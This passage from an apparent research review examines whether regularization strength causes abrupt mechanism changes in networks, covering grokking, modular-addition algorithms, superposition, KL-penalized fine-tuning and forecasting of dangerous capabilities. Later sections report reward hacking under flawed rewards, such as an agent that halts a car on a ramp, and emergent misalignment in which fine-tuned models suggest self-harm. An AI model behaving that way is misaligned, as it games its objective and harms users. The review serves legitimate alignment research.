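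*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues instead that a smaller norm matters because it raises the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the weights. Measurements by Truong and colleagues suggest that this does not fully explain the delay in their networks. Raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times normal lengthened the delay 19-fold, though it reduces the effective learning rate by only about a third. Changing the learning rate itself eightfold altered the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

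The weight norm affects the timing of grokking much less in networks with normalization layers. When Truong and colleagues added such layers to a small attention network, holding the norm of one group of weights at a higher value delayed grokking by at most about a factor of two. Xu and Verma's transformers have normalization layers, so the roughly 1/β delay in those networks needs a different explanation, which may be the effective learning rate after all.

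A small norm helps only if solutions with small weights generalize. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the solution with the smallest L2 norm memorizes the training data. Weight decay alone makes the error on unseen data drop abruptly during training, but the model never learns the true rule without an L1 penalty. In that problem, there is no L2 strength at which the model switches from memorizing to generalizing.

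If something other than weight decay also drives the slow stage, the delay should be proportional to 1/(β + β₀), where β is the decay strength and β₀ is the contribution of everything else. The delay would then stay finite at zero decay, and the delay in steps multiplied by β would fall as decay weakens. In Xu's networks this product rises, so any such contribution must be small there, although it must be substantial in the networks that grok without decay.

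### Testing the claimed phase transitions

Two more claims of a phase transition concern variables other than decay. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) measures how the size of bursts in the gradients scales with the size of the network. The resulting number rises from 0.90 before grokking to 1.20 afterwards, but it rises continuously over training time, with no jump or kink as it passes 1.

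*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* makes a stronger case for a transition, but it varied the amount of data and kept weight decay at 1.0. It trained on different shares of all possible sums, with 50 seeds per condition, and increased the modulus p, its measure of system size, from 53 to 397. The change occurred at a share of about 0.4 and became sharper as p increased. Near the boundary, the seeds formed a single cluster, which counts against a first-order transition, but the Binder cumulant at the two largest sizes suggested one. All runs ended by 40,000 steps, so slow training near the boundary may have contributed to the result. Rubin and colleagues' mixed phase, another argument for a transition in grokking, also comes from varying data and noise.

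The table applies the tests for abruptness to each claim.

| Claim | Varied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xu: critical decay near 0.3 | Decay | Delay follows roughly 1/β through this value; no transition |
| Verma: memorizing to grokking at 0.0158 | Decay | Probably set by the training budget; no sharpening with network size |
| Verma: collapse at 10 | Decay | Possibly a true transition; no fine grid or downward sweep |
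| Pracher and colleagues: cutoff at strong decay | Decay and learning rate | Smooth in the theory; one network per setting |
| *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* | Training time | Continuous |
| *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* | Amount of data | Sharpens with size; order undecided |

Almost all of these sweeps over decay classify networks by their scores. Xu is one of the few to compare the internals of networks that had finished grokking at different decay strengths. Xu counts how many independent directions of the training path are needed to rebuild a network that performs both tasks. The averages, over three seeds each, were 8.3 directions at a decay of 0.1, 7.7 at 0.2, 5.7 at 0.3, 5.0 at 0.5 and 6.3 at 1.0. They show no clear break, but this measure could miss a change in mechanism, because two networks could need the same number of directions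 and still add in different ways.

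## Does the network switch to a different algorithm?

Few researchers have worked out how each network in a sweep computes its answers. In *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) did so for a deliberately easy task, summing the absolute values of 16 numbers. They varied β over twelve orders of magnitude and found three different algorithms.

### Three ways to add up absolute values

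The networks have one hidden layer of 48 neurons with swish activations. Swish is a smoothed version of ReLU, so the first two formulas below use ReLU for simplicity.

The double-sided algorithm gives each input two neurons, one for its positive part and one for its negative part:

Σ|xᵢ| = Σ ReLU(xᵢ) + Σ ReLU(−xᵢ)

For the inputs 3, −2 and 1, the positive parts add up to 4 and the negative part is 2, for a total of 6. This algorithm takes 32 neurons for 16 inputs, and it was the only one Liao and colleagues had expected to find.

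The pudding algorithm uses one neuron per input and corrects the result with the plain sum of the inputs:

Σ|xᵢ| = 2 Σ ReLU(xᵢ) − Σ xᵢ

For the same inputs, twice the positive parts is 8 and the plain sum is 2, and subtracting the second from the first again gives 6. One extra neuron can supply the plain sum, so 17 neurons are enough. A mirrored version uses the negative parts and adds the plain sum. The networks almost always carried out this algorithm imperfectly.

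The convexity algorithm is only an approximation. Each hidden neuron takes a random combination of all the inputs, and the output adds up the results:

Σ|xᵢ| ≈ c · Σⱼ swish(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ)

Here W holds the random weights and c is a constant. The sum of absolute values is a bowl-shaped function of the inputs. Many randomly oriented swish functions also add up to a bowl, but one with a slightly different shape. With many neurons and normally distributed weights, the output depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so it is the same for (5, 0) and (3, 4), even though their absolute values add up to 5 and 7.

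A switch between these algorithms also changes the error, unlike one between a lookup table and a trigonometric circuit.

### From simple to accurate

Liao and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, to generate these networks. The hypernetwork can set weights by applying general rules or by storing information about particular weights. Its loss is E + βD, where E is the error of the generated network and D, a KL divergence, measures how much stored information the hypernetwork uses. The βD term penalizes irregular weights rather than large ones.

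The convexity algorithm appeared at the largest values of β, the pudding algorithm at smaller ones and the double-sided algorithm at the smallest. As β falls, the networks move from the simplest and least accurate algorithm to the most complex and most accurate. The pudding algorithm was the most common overall.

Two order parameters identify the algorithm automatically. One is the size of the strongest connection in the first layer, which is small under the convexity algorithm. The other, double-sidedness, takes the weaker of each input's strongest positive and strongest negative weights, then divides the lowest of these values across all inputs by the median weight size. It is high only if every input has strong connections of both signs, as the double-sided algorithm requires. On a plot of these measures, the networks formed roughly three clusters, as expected if the best solution changes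 abruptly.

The boundaries in β also look less like a product of the training budget than those in the grokking sweeps. Every run began with the convexity algorithm. In many runs, only the networks at low β then moved on to other algorithms. The boundary between the low-β and high-β networks moved to larger β during training but then stabilized.

### One hypernetwork for every β

For each of 33 random seeds, Liao and colleagues trained one hypernetwork for all values of β. A small additional network took log β as input and set the hypernetwork's weights, and each training step used a newly drawn β. They then swept β by giving each finished hypernetwork 30 values between 10⁻¹² and 1, so the sweep was neither fresh nor annealed. It produced 990 networks, but only 33 were independent of one another.

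This design makes it harder to tell how abrupt the changes are. For a fixed draw of the hypernetwork's random inputs, the generated weights are a continuous function of β, so they can change steeply but cannot jump, even if the best network does. Gradual changes in such a sweep would therefore prove little. The clusters are more informative because they appeared despite this smoothing. But Liao and colleagues drew the cluster boundaries by hand, and each β was about 2.6 times the previous one, a spacing too coarse to measure how wide a transition is.

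The straight-line argument could help without further training. If no network between two clusters has the lowest E + βD at any β, the best network jumps from one cluster to the other as β changes.

With some seeds, the hypernetwork generated pudding networks at every β, and D was close to zero. Liao and colleagues suspected that these hypernetworks assigned hidden neurons to inputs at random, which requires no stored information, while those from other seeds had memorized an assignment. To test this, they removed the part of the hypernetwork that supplies stored information. Only the hypernetworks that were insensitive to β still produced working networks. The penalty on the pudding algorithm can therefore be large or almost zero, depending on how the hypernetwork constructs it, so the β at which an algorithm appears depends on its construction as well as on the algorithm itself.

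The greatest uncertainty is whether any of this applies to ordinary training. When Liao and colleagues trained the same small network with Adam, it reached a lower error than the generated networks, but its weights had no clear pattern. They guessed that it used an untidy pudding algorithm, with several neurons of either sign for each input and the leftover neurons correcting the result. They did not train such networks at different penalty strengths. A sweep over weight decay might produce the same three clusters or a continuous range of untidy mixtures.

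### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues studied networks that all reach 100 per cent accuracy on modular addition, so a switch of algorithm would not show in their accuracy. They varied an architectural setting rather than regularization, and kept weight decay at 2 throughout the main experiments. Their work is still relevant here because it is the best-developed attempt to tell apart two algorithms that give the same answers.

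Both algorithms place numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 1 is at 30 degrees and 3 is at 90. To compute 1 + 3, the Clock algorithm, the trigonometric circuit that Nanda and colleagues reconstructed, adds the two angles to get 120 degrees, the position of 4. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which attention can do.

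The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points. For 1 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 60 degrees, half of 120. The midpoint of 0 and 4 lies in the same direction, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 in the opposite direction. All pairs that add up to 4 therefore have midpoints on a single line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. To find the answer, the network only has to identify which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

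This step requires doubling the midpoint's angle and ignoring which side of the centre it is on. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, as they do in the double-sided algorithm. In one network that Zhong and colleagues fully reverse-engineered, 44 hidden neurons performed this step for a single circle.

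The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the answers differ. This weakness appears in the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and zero for numbers opposite each other on the circle. Pizza networks compensate for the low values by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in such a network, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent. With three circles it was 91 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a Clock network with three circles.

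Two order parameters follow from the difference between the formulas. Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on a − b. It is the average standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. Values below 0.4 are typical of Pizza, and higher values are typical of Clock. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a candidate answer's score responds to small changes in the stored positions of a and b. It is close to 1 for Pizza, which simply adds the two positions, and lower for Clock. In the two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, distance irrelevance was 0.17 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock, and gradient symmetricity was 0.99 for Pizza and 0.33 for Clock.

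#### A boundary set by the architecture

Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate that blends between giving every position the same fixed weight, at 0, and ordinary learned attention, at 1. They trained one-layer transformers with random attention rates and with widths between 32 and 512.

Networks with low attention rates mostly used Pizza, and those with high rates mostly used Clock. The boundary was almost a straight line on a plot of rate against width, and wider networks needed a higher rate to use Clock. The proposed reason is that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. But the boundary isn't strict. After several tries with full attention at a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained a network that met their definition of Pizza.

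Architecture can also rule out an algorithm. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies four algorithmic phases in transformers that learn from examples in their input. All four appeared in every tested variation of architecture and data except a one-layer model, which lacked two of them. The circuits that implement those two phases explain their absence.

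Zhong and colleagues call the change from Pizza to Clock sharp, but they also describe it as continuous and suggest that some networks are hybrids that use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Both descriptions could be right if each circle switches abruptly, much as individual neurons do in the mixed phase of Rubin and colleagues, while the average over the whole network changes in smaller steps. Measuring both order parameters separately for each circle would show whether the circles switch this way.

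The published boundary line does not show whether the change is a jump or a slow drift. Zhong and colleagues sorted the networks with fixed cutoffs, such as a distance irrelevance of 0.6, and then fitted the line by logistic regression. This procedure produces a boundary in either case. The main plots also leave out networks whose stored numbers did not form circles, and the algorithms of these networks are largely unknown. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and around a tenth of those with two to four layers had circles.

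#### One algorithm after all?

The evidence of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm comes from groups of neurons with the same frequency. Before the activation function, the input to a neuron in the first hidden layer is approximately

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are phases that the network learns. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the group carries only the sum of the two points on the circle. This sum has the same direction as the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm and is twice as long. If the phases are independent, the group carries the two points separately. Neither case gives the sum of angles that the Clock algorithm requires at this stage.

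Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the original Clock network and found that two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation within a group. The points formed the same disc as in the Pizza network. Both types of network then turn the disc into something close to a circle at the output. Attention still makes some difference, since a few neurons in networks with learned attention also contain a term that depends on a + b, as expected under the Clock algorithm.

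How similar the two types are depends on the measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and compared them using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when the distributions are identical. The last column of the table shows, for reference, a network without attention that receives the two numbers side by side and keeps them separate in its first layer.

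| What is compared | Fixed against learned attention | Learned attention against the reference network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to which neurons respond most | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.10 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.24 |

Fixed and learned attention are about a fifth as far apart as learned attention and the reference network by the first two measures, but more than half as far apart by gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two types are very close under all metrics, but the gradient symmetricity result does not support this well. Part of the remaining difference could come from training, because the networks with learned attention were trained with an L2 penalty 25 times as strong and a learning rate three times as high.

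If the reinterpretation is right, networks do not switch algorithms at the boundary between Pizza and Clock. They begin the same way on both sides, but differ in how far the phases drift apart and how much attention adds. Networks would then vary continuously across the boundary, which fits the reports of hybrids. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks only at attention rates of 0 and 1. Nobody has examined the phases near the boundary, so they could still change abruptly there.

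The closest evidence on regularization itself comes from *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), in which McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fitted the formula above to neurons in networks trained at many learning rates and 12 weight decay strengths. The formula remained the best description of the first hidden layer in transformers across all these settings. This is evidence against a switch to a different kind of neuron within that range, but a good fit would not reveal a change in how many frequencies or neurons the network uses.

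### Superposition and weight decay

Regularization can also change how much a network relies on superposition, where feature directions overlap because there are more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a small model of this in 2022, and a version of it produced the polygons discussed under singular learning theory. They studied how the data affect superposition, which is more likely when features are rare and similar in importance. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) kept the data fixed and used weight decay to control superposition.

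In most of the experiments, the network has 1,000 features to store in 10 to 100 dimensions. Each feature has its own vector of weights, whose length is near 1 if the network stores the feature and near zero if it does not.

Under positive weight decay, the network stores the most frequent features, roughly as many as it has dimensions, and its error comes from the features it leaves out. This is weak superposition. Under negative decay, which makes short vectors grow, the network stores nearly all the features, and its error comes from interference between them. In this regime, called strong superposition, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions for a wide range of feature frequencies, whereas in weak superposition the rate depends on how quickly the frequencies fall from common to rare features.

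Liu and colleagues say that weight decay tunes superposition smoothly, but their sweep is too coarse to show this. They tested ten evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, with none between −0.11 and 0.11, which is around where the regime changes from strong to weak superposition.

The training rule also changes when the decay crosses zero. Positive decay shrinks every vector by a fixed fraction, whereas negative decay pulls its length towards 1. For a vector of length 0.1 and a learning rate of η, a decay of 0.1 removes 0.01η from the length at each step, while a decay of −0.1 adds 0.09η. A sudden change near zero could therefore come from the rule rather than the network. A fine sweep over only positive values would avoid this problem.

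Even if the share of stored features changes smoothly, individual features could still appear or vanish abruptly. Under positive decay, the lengths of the feature vectors cluster near 0 and 1. This looks like the cascade in deep linear networks, where features vanish one by one, but limited space could also explain it. A network with room for only 100 features would store the 100 most frequent and ignore the rest, which would produce two clusters at a single decay strength even if no length jumps as the decay changes. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to follow the length of one feature's vector as the decay changes.

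The decay strengths in this model don't carry over to language models, which don't need negative decay to reach strong superposition. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in the output layers of all four families of language models they analysed. They suggest that the cross-entropy error used to train language models may favour superposition.

### Counting mechanisms

Whether a sweep contains a switch of mechanism depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. McCracken and colleagues describe it broadly, arguing that Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention all use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem about remainders into smaller ones. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10,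 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split in this way. Instead, each group of neurons responds to numbers that lie close together on a circle with its own spacing. Every group narrows down the possible answers, and the number of groups needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues compare this template to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures.

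The description is so broad that almost any network with periodic neurons at several frequencies fits it. A change from a lookup table to a rule would count as a change of algorithm under this description, but some changes that are large by other standards would not. A network with a fixed input code and one hidden layer uses about half as many frequencies as the modulus (29 for a modulus of 59), while one with a trainable input code or a second hidden layer uses only a handful. McCracken and colleagues themselves call this a phase transition, although the abstract algorithm is the same in both cases.

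A finer description separates the algorithm from the number of neurons that carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a 256-neuron layer on addition modulo 31. Under ordinary training with Adam, the layer had an effective size of about 154 neurons, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. A neuron stays in use when its learning signal is strong enough compared with forces such as weight decay. When they gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal, the effective size rose to 254. Adjusting each neuron's weight decay to the strength of its signal had a similar effect.

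The algorithm stayed the same, while accuracy on unseen sums fell slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. Most of the change in effective size came early, with a rise from 60 to 93 per cent of the layer by the time the learning signals were a quarter of the way to being equal. The larger circuits withstood the loss of neurons better, while the smaller ones adapted to subtraction about twice as fast. Someone predicting how a network will respond to damage or further training therefore has reason to treat the two as different mechanisms.

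It can be unclear how many mechanisms even a single network has. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a circuit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that handles addition in general. The circuit runs several computations in parallel, each of which leaves the answer ambiguous by itself. One could count this circuit as one mechanism or several, as one could a Pizza network with three circles.

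In a single sweep over weight decay, one feature could vanish abruptly and the number of active neurons could fall gradually while the algorithm stays the same. Researchers studying sudden change therefore have to choose a level of description before they choose an order parameter.

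## Penalties in the fine-tuning of language models

When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, they typically add a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. Several researchers have varied the strength of this penalty, but they measured the models' outputs rather than their internal mechanisms.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from human comparisons to score responses, and fine-tuning then raises the language model's average score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which training maximizes:

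average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives response y, and π₀(y) is the original model's probability for it. The KL term is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the tuned model's responses. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. Without the penalty, the tuned model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model.

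Unlike weight decay, the KL penalty acts on outputs, so even a tiny change in the weights can raise it sharply if the outputs change, and a large one has no effect on it if they stay the same. The penalty is therefore the same for any two mechanisms that give identical outputs on the prompts where it applies. Varying β can make a model switch between mechanisms only if their outputs differ somewhere, or if training happens to reach one more easily than the other.

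Staying close to the original model is also not necessarily safe. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced reward hacking. Raising the penalty strength β to 0.3 cancelled this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

### Why the ideal solution never jumps

The straight-line argument still applies here, with the negative reward in place of the error, but the available solutions are different. If a model could give any probability to any response, the best one would be

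π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(reward(y)/β)

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the best model at a given KL distance is unique, and that any model with nearly as much reward within that distance must be close to it. No distant model can therefore come close enough in reward to replace it as the best. The best model also changes smoothly with the penalty strength β, so even a fast change is a smooth crossover.

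Such a crossover can be steep enough to look like a jump in a coarse sweep of β. Suppose one kind of response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. If the original model gives the rewarded response 1 per cent of the time, its probability under the formula is 7 per cent at β = 0.5, 60 per cent at β = 0.2 and over 99 per cent at β = 0.1. If the original model gives it once in a million times, its probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent as β falls from 0.086 to 0.062.

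Training cannot adjust each response's probability separately in a real model, because all the probabilities depend on the same weights. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how large the effect can be in very simple models, which generate each symbol from the previous one alone. At β = 0.02, these models produced valid outputs 99.6 per cent of the time but concentrated on very few of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average distance from the target distribution was 0.70, although models of the same kind could get within 0.36.

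The path that training takes can also affect the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two schedules that have the same ideal solution at every stage. One gradually lowered β, and the other kept β fixed but repeatedly replaced the reference model with the current one. Replacing the reference model gave better results. Neither paper reports an abrupt change, but both show that trained models can end up far from the smoothly varying ideal solution.

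### Smooth decline and sudden shifts under a flawed reward

The best-known measurements of what happens as a model moves away from its starting point come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "true" judge and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then fine-tuned a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against the smaller ones. The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the reward being optimized kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the original model, the true reward followed

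d · (a − b ln d)

where a and b are fitted constants. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and has no kink or jump there. The constant b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

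Gao and colleagues mainly varied the size of the reward model and how far the language model moved from its starting point, and set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of experiments. In that set, the true reward at a given distance was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the model stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending training early would. If the stopping distance changes smoothly with the penalty strength β, the true reward must as well. They warned that their result may depend heavily on other training settings.

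In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported much more sudden changes. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and a video game. More capable agents scored lower on the true reward in five cases, and the drop was sudden in four of them.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy road. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Small networks merge, slightly slowing the other cars. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp, which keeps traffic on the main road fast but leaves the car's passengers stuck.

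Pan and colleagues mainly varied network size, and also tested training time, action precision and observation quality. They did not vary a penalty, so their thresholds are not thresholds in β. The contrast with Gao and colleagues' results may come partly from the tasks. In the driving task, merging and stopping are distinct strategies, and a car that half merges probably does worse than one that does either, so the trade-off curve dips between them. A text response, by contrast, can get worse in many small steps.

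### Sweeps over the penalty in 2026

Song and Zhu (2026) report the smoothest result in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model, to choose which of several safety tests to run next, using eight values of β from 0.2 to 5. Their order parameter is a correlation that measures how closely the model's moves between tests follow one overall ranking. It equals 1 when the ranking explains the moves perfectly.

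Training updated the reference model after each round, so the total pull away from the original model grew from round to round. Training also stopped short of the ideal solution at small β. Song and Zhu corrected for this with one fitted factor per run. After the correction, the order parameter in every run lay close to the same smooth curve, roughly 1/√(1 + θβ²), where θ is a constant.

This is good evidence that the model's choices change smoothly, but the task makes smoothness likely. The model picks one of seven options at each step, and a network with nine billion parameters can represent almost any set of seven probabilities, so it comes close to the ideal case. Song and Zhu did not examine the model's internals.

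In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) reports phase transitions and hysteresis in models fine-tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Pollanen trained a fresh copy of each of three models, all with about seven billion parameters, at each of 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Qwen-1.5 changed smoothly, and LLaMA-2 changed on some tests but not on logic. Mistral's score on three logic questions was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and negative at the other ten values.

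The evidence for a sharp transition in Mistral is weak. The logic score forms a broad hump, rising from about −0.65 at β = 0.001 to a peak barely above zero, at 0.16, then falling to about −0.4. Its standard deviation across five seeds at β = 0.006 was about 0.13, so chance could explain several of the changes of sign. The largest step in Mistral's results was in its score for following formats, which fell from 4.44 to −0.62 between the two lowest values of β, though this was a single run.

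The test for hysteresis compared 200 training steps at β = 0.01 with 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The second route gave worse logic scores on average over five seeds (−0.12 against 0.29). But it also involved twice as much training, and Pollanen did not test 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training could have caused the decline.

Pollanen also treats a larger β as more pressure on the model to change. Under the usual convention, which *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) follows, a larger β means stronger regularization. Under that convention, the second route is a short annealed sweep from strong to weak regularization, and the claim that high β damages the model would mean that staying close to the original model damages it.

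Pollanen's tests also measure only outputs. One internal quantity to measure is how weight changes are distributed across layers. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO reduced toxic language through small weight changes spread over all layers, whereas an earlier study of fine-tuning on synthetic tasks had found changes concentrated in late layers. The paper conjectures that the KL term explains the difference. One could test this by varying β and recording how much of the total weight change falls in the late layers.

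### Narrow and general misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a clearer case of two competing solutions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm. Training had produced a general solution, in which the model misbehaves broadly, although a narrow solution, in which it only writes insecure code, would also have fit the data.

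Later that year, Turner, Soligo and co-authors obtained a narrow solution by adding a KL penalty on prompts outside the training domain. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their finding that the general solution needs a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. After a little more training without the penalty, the narrow model became broadly misaligned again.

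Let C be a solution's loss without the KL penalty, including any cost of large weight changes, and K its KL distance from the original model outside the training domain. The narrow solution N and the general solution G tie at

β = (C_N − C_G) / (K_G − K_N)

Above this value, the narrow solution is better. A model with unlimited freedom would be narrow at any β above zero, because it could fit the fine-tuning data equally well while leaving its other answers unchanged. A threshold well above zero would therefore show how strongly the shared weights tie the two kinds of behaviour together.

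The change would be gradual if there were good compromises between N and G, such as a model that misbehaves only on related topics or gives harmful answers to unrelated questions less often. The relapse after the penalty was removed suggests that the narrow solution is not metastable at β = 0, or that any barrier around it is low, but it does not show what happens at small positive β.

#### The closest thing to a sweep

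Nobody appears to have tested closely spaced penalty strengths around this threshold. Kaczér and colleagues come closest, with five strengths on Qwen2.5-7B and four harmful datasets. The table shows the percentage of responses that were coherent but misaligned, first on general questions and then on questions from the training domain.

| β | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
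| 0 | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 53.4 | 19.6 / 16.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 13.8 / 15.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 0.1 / 3.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 2.7 |

As the penalty strength β increases, broad misalignment falls before narrow misalignment in all four datasets. At β = 0.03, broad misalignment from medical advice has roughly halved while narrow misalignment is unchanged, and the model trained on code is close to a purely narrow solution. Stronger penalties suppress both kinds, partly because Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the training examples, where it also opposes the narrow behaviour.

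Each β is about three times the previous one and each result comes from a single run, so the steep fall in broad misalignment between β = 0.03 and β = 0.1 could be a jump or a smooth crossover. The percentages are also averages over 24 questions, so the gradual overall trend could hide abrupt changes on individual questions at different values of β.

Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped, and their results hint that learning is all-or-nothing. Accuracy reached 30 to 38 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 0 or 1 per cent at β = 0.1. On ordinary mathematics problems, by contrast, the accuracy of a smaller model trained by reinforcement learning fell gradually, from 91 per cent without a penalty to 88, 78 and 61 per cent at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The operator task would be a good one for testing more closely spaced values of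 β, with a continuous score in place of exact matches.

#### What to measure inside the model

Researchers have so far looked for order parameters mostly for changes during training rather than changes with β. Turner, Soligo and co-authors reported in 2025 that the added weights in small fine-tuned models changed direction rapidly during training, around the time misaligned behaviour could emerge. Arnold and Lörch, also in 2025, used questions about the model's answers, scored by another language model, as order parameters for the same change.

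A single misalignment rate would be a poor order parameter for a sweep of regularization strength. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. Different kinds can also appear at different times. *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop paper, followed one model through fine-tuning on medical data and found that made-up claims increased early.

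Internal measures may detect a change that behavioural tests miss. The forum post *emergent misalignment evident in activations at low* describes a sweep over the share of bad medical advice in the training data. Activations showed signs of misalignment when 5 per cent of the data was bad, but the best behavioural tests detected it only at 50 per cent or more. A behavioural threshold in such a sweep could be the point at which misalignment becomes strong enough for the test to detect.

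But it is unclear which internal signs are reliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost instantly, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. With lengths equalized, the models could be made misaligned and realigned repeatedly. A sweep over β would need the same control, since a penalty on outputs can also change response length.

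No published study appears to have tracked how a model's internal mechanism changes across finely spaced KL penalty strengths. The narrow and general solutions are a good starting point for such a study, because researchers can already produce both from the same model and the same harmful data.

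## What sudden changes would mean for predicting dangerous capabilities

If a model's mechanism can change abruptly, tests on today's models may be a poor guide to what later models can do. The argument for this worry has four premises.

1. Safety decisions extrapolate from tests on earlier or smaller models.
2. Some mechanisms appear by a jump as developers scale models up.
3. A jump in mechanism brings a jump in capability, meaning what the model can do.
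4. Nothing that developers can measure beforehand warns of the jump.

If all of these are true, people may not notice that a forecast has failed until a model already has a dangerous capability. Small experiments support parts of the argument, but none has tested all of it.

### Forecasts and direct tests

Developers also test new models before release, so they do not rely on extrapolation alone. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. Preliminary tests on Astra, then an upcoming model, provided a warning that did not depend on any trend. After those tests, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it scaled up the testing of its safeguards.

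Direct tests come too late for some decisions, though. A developer has to decide whether to train a model, and how to protect its weights from theft, before there is anything to test. Forecasts matter even more for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the developer can't recall them afterward. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. But it added that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps of two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

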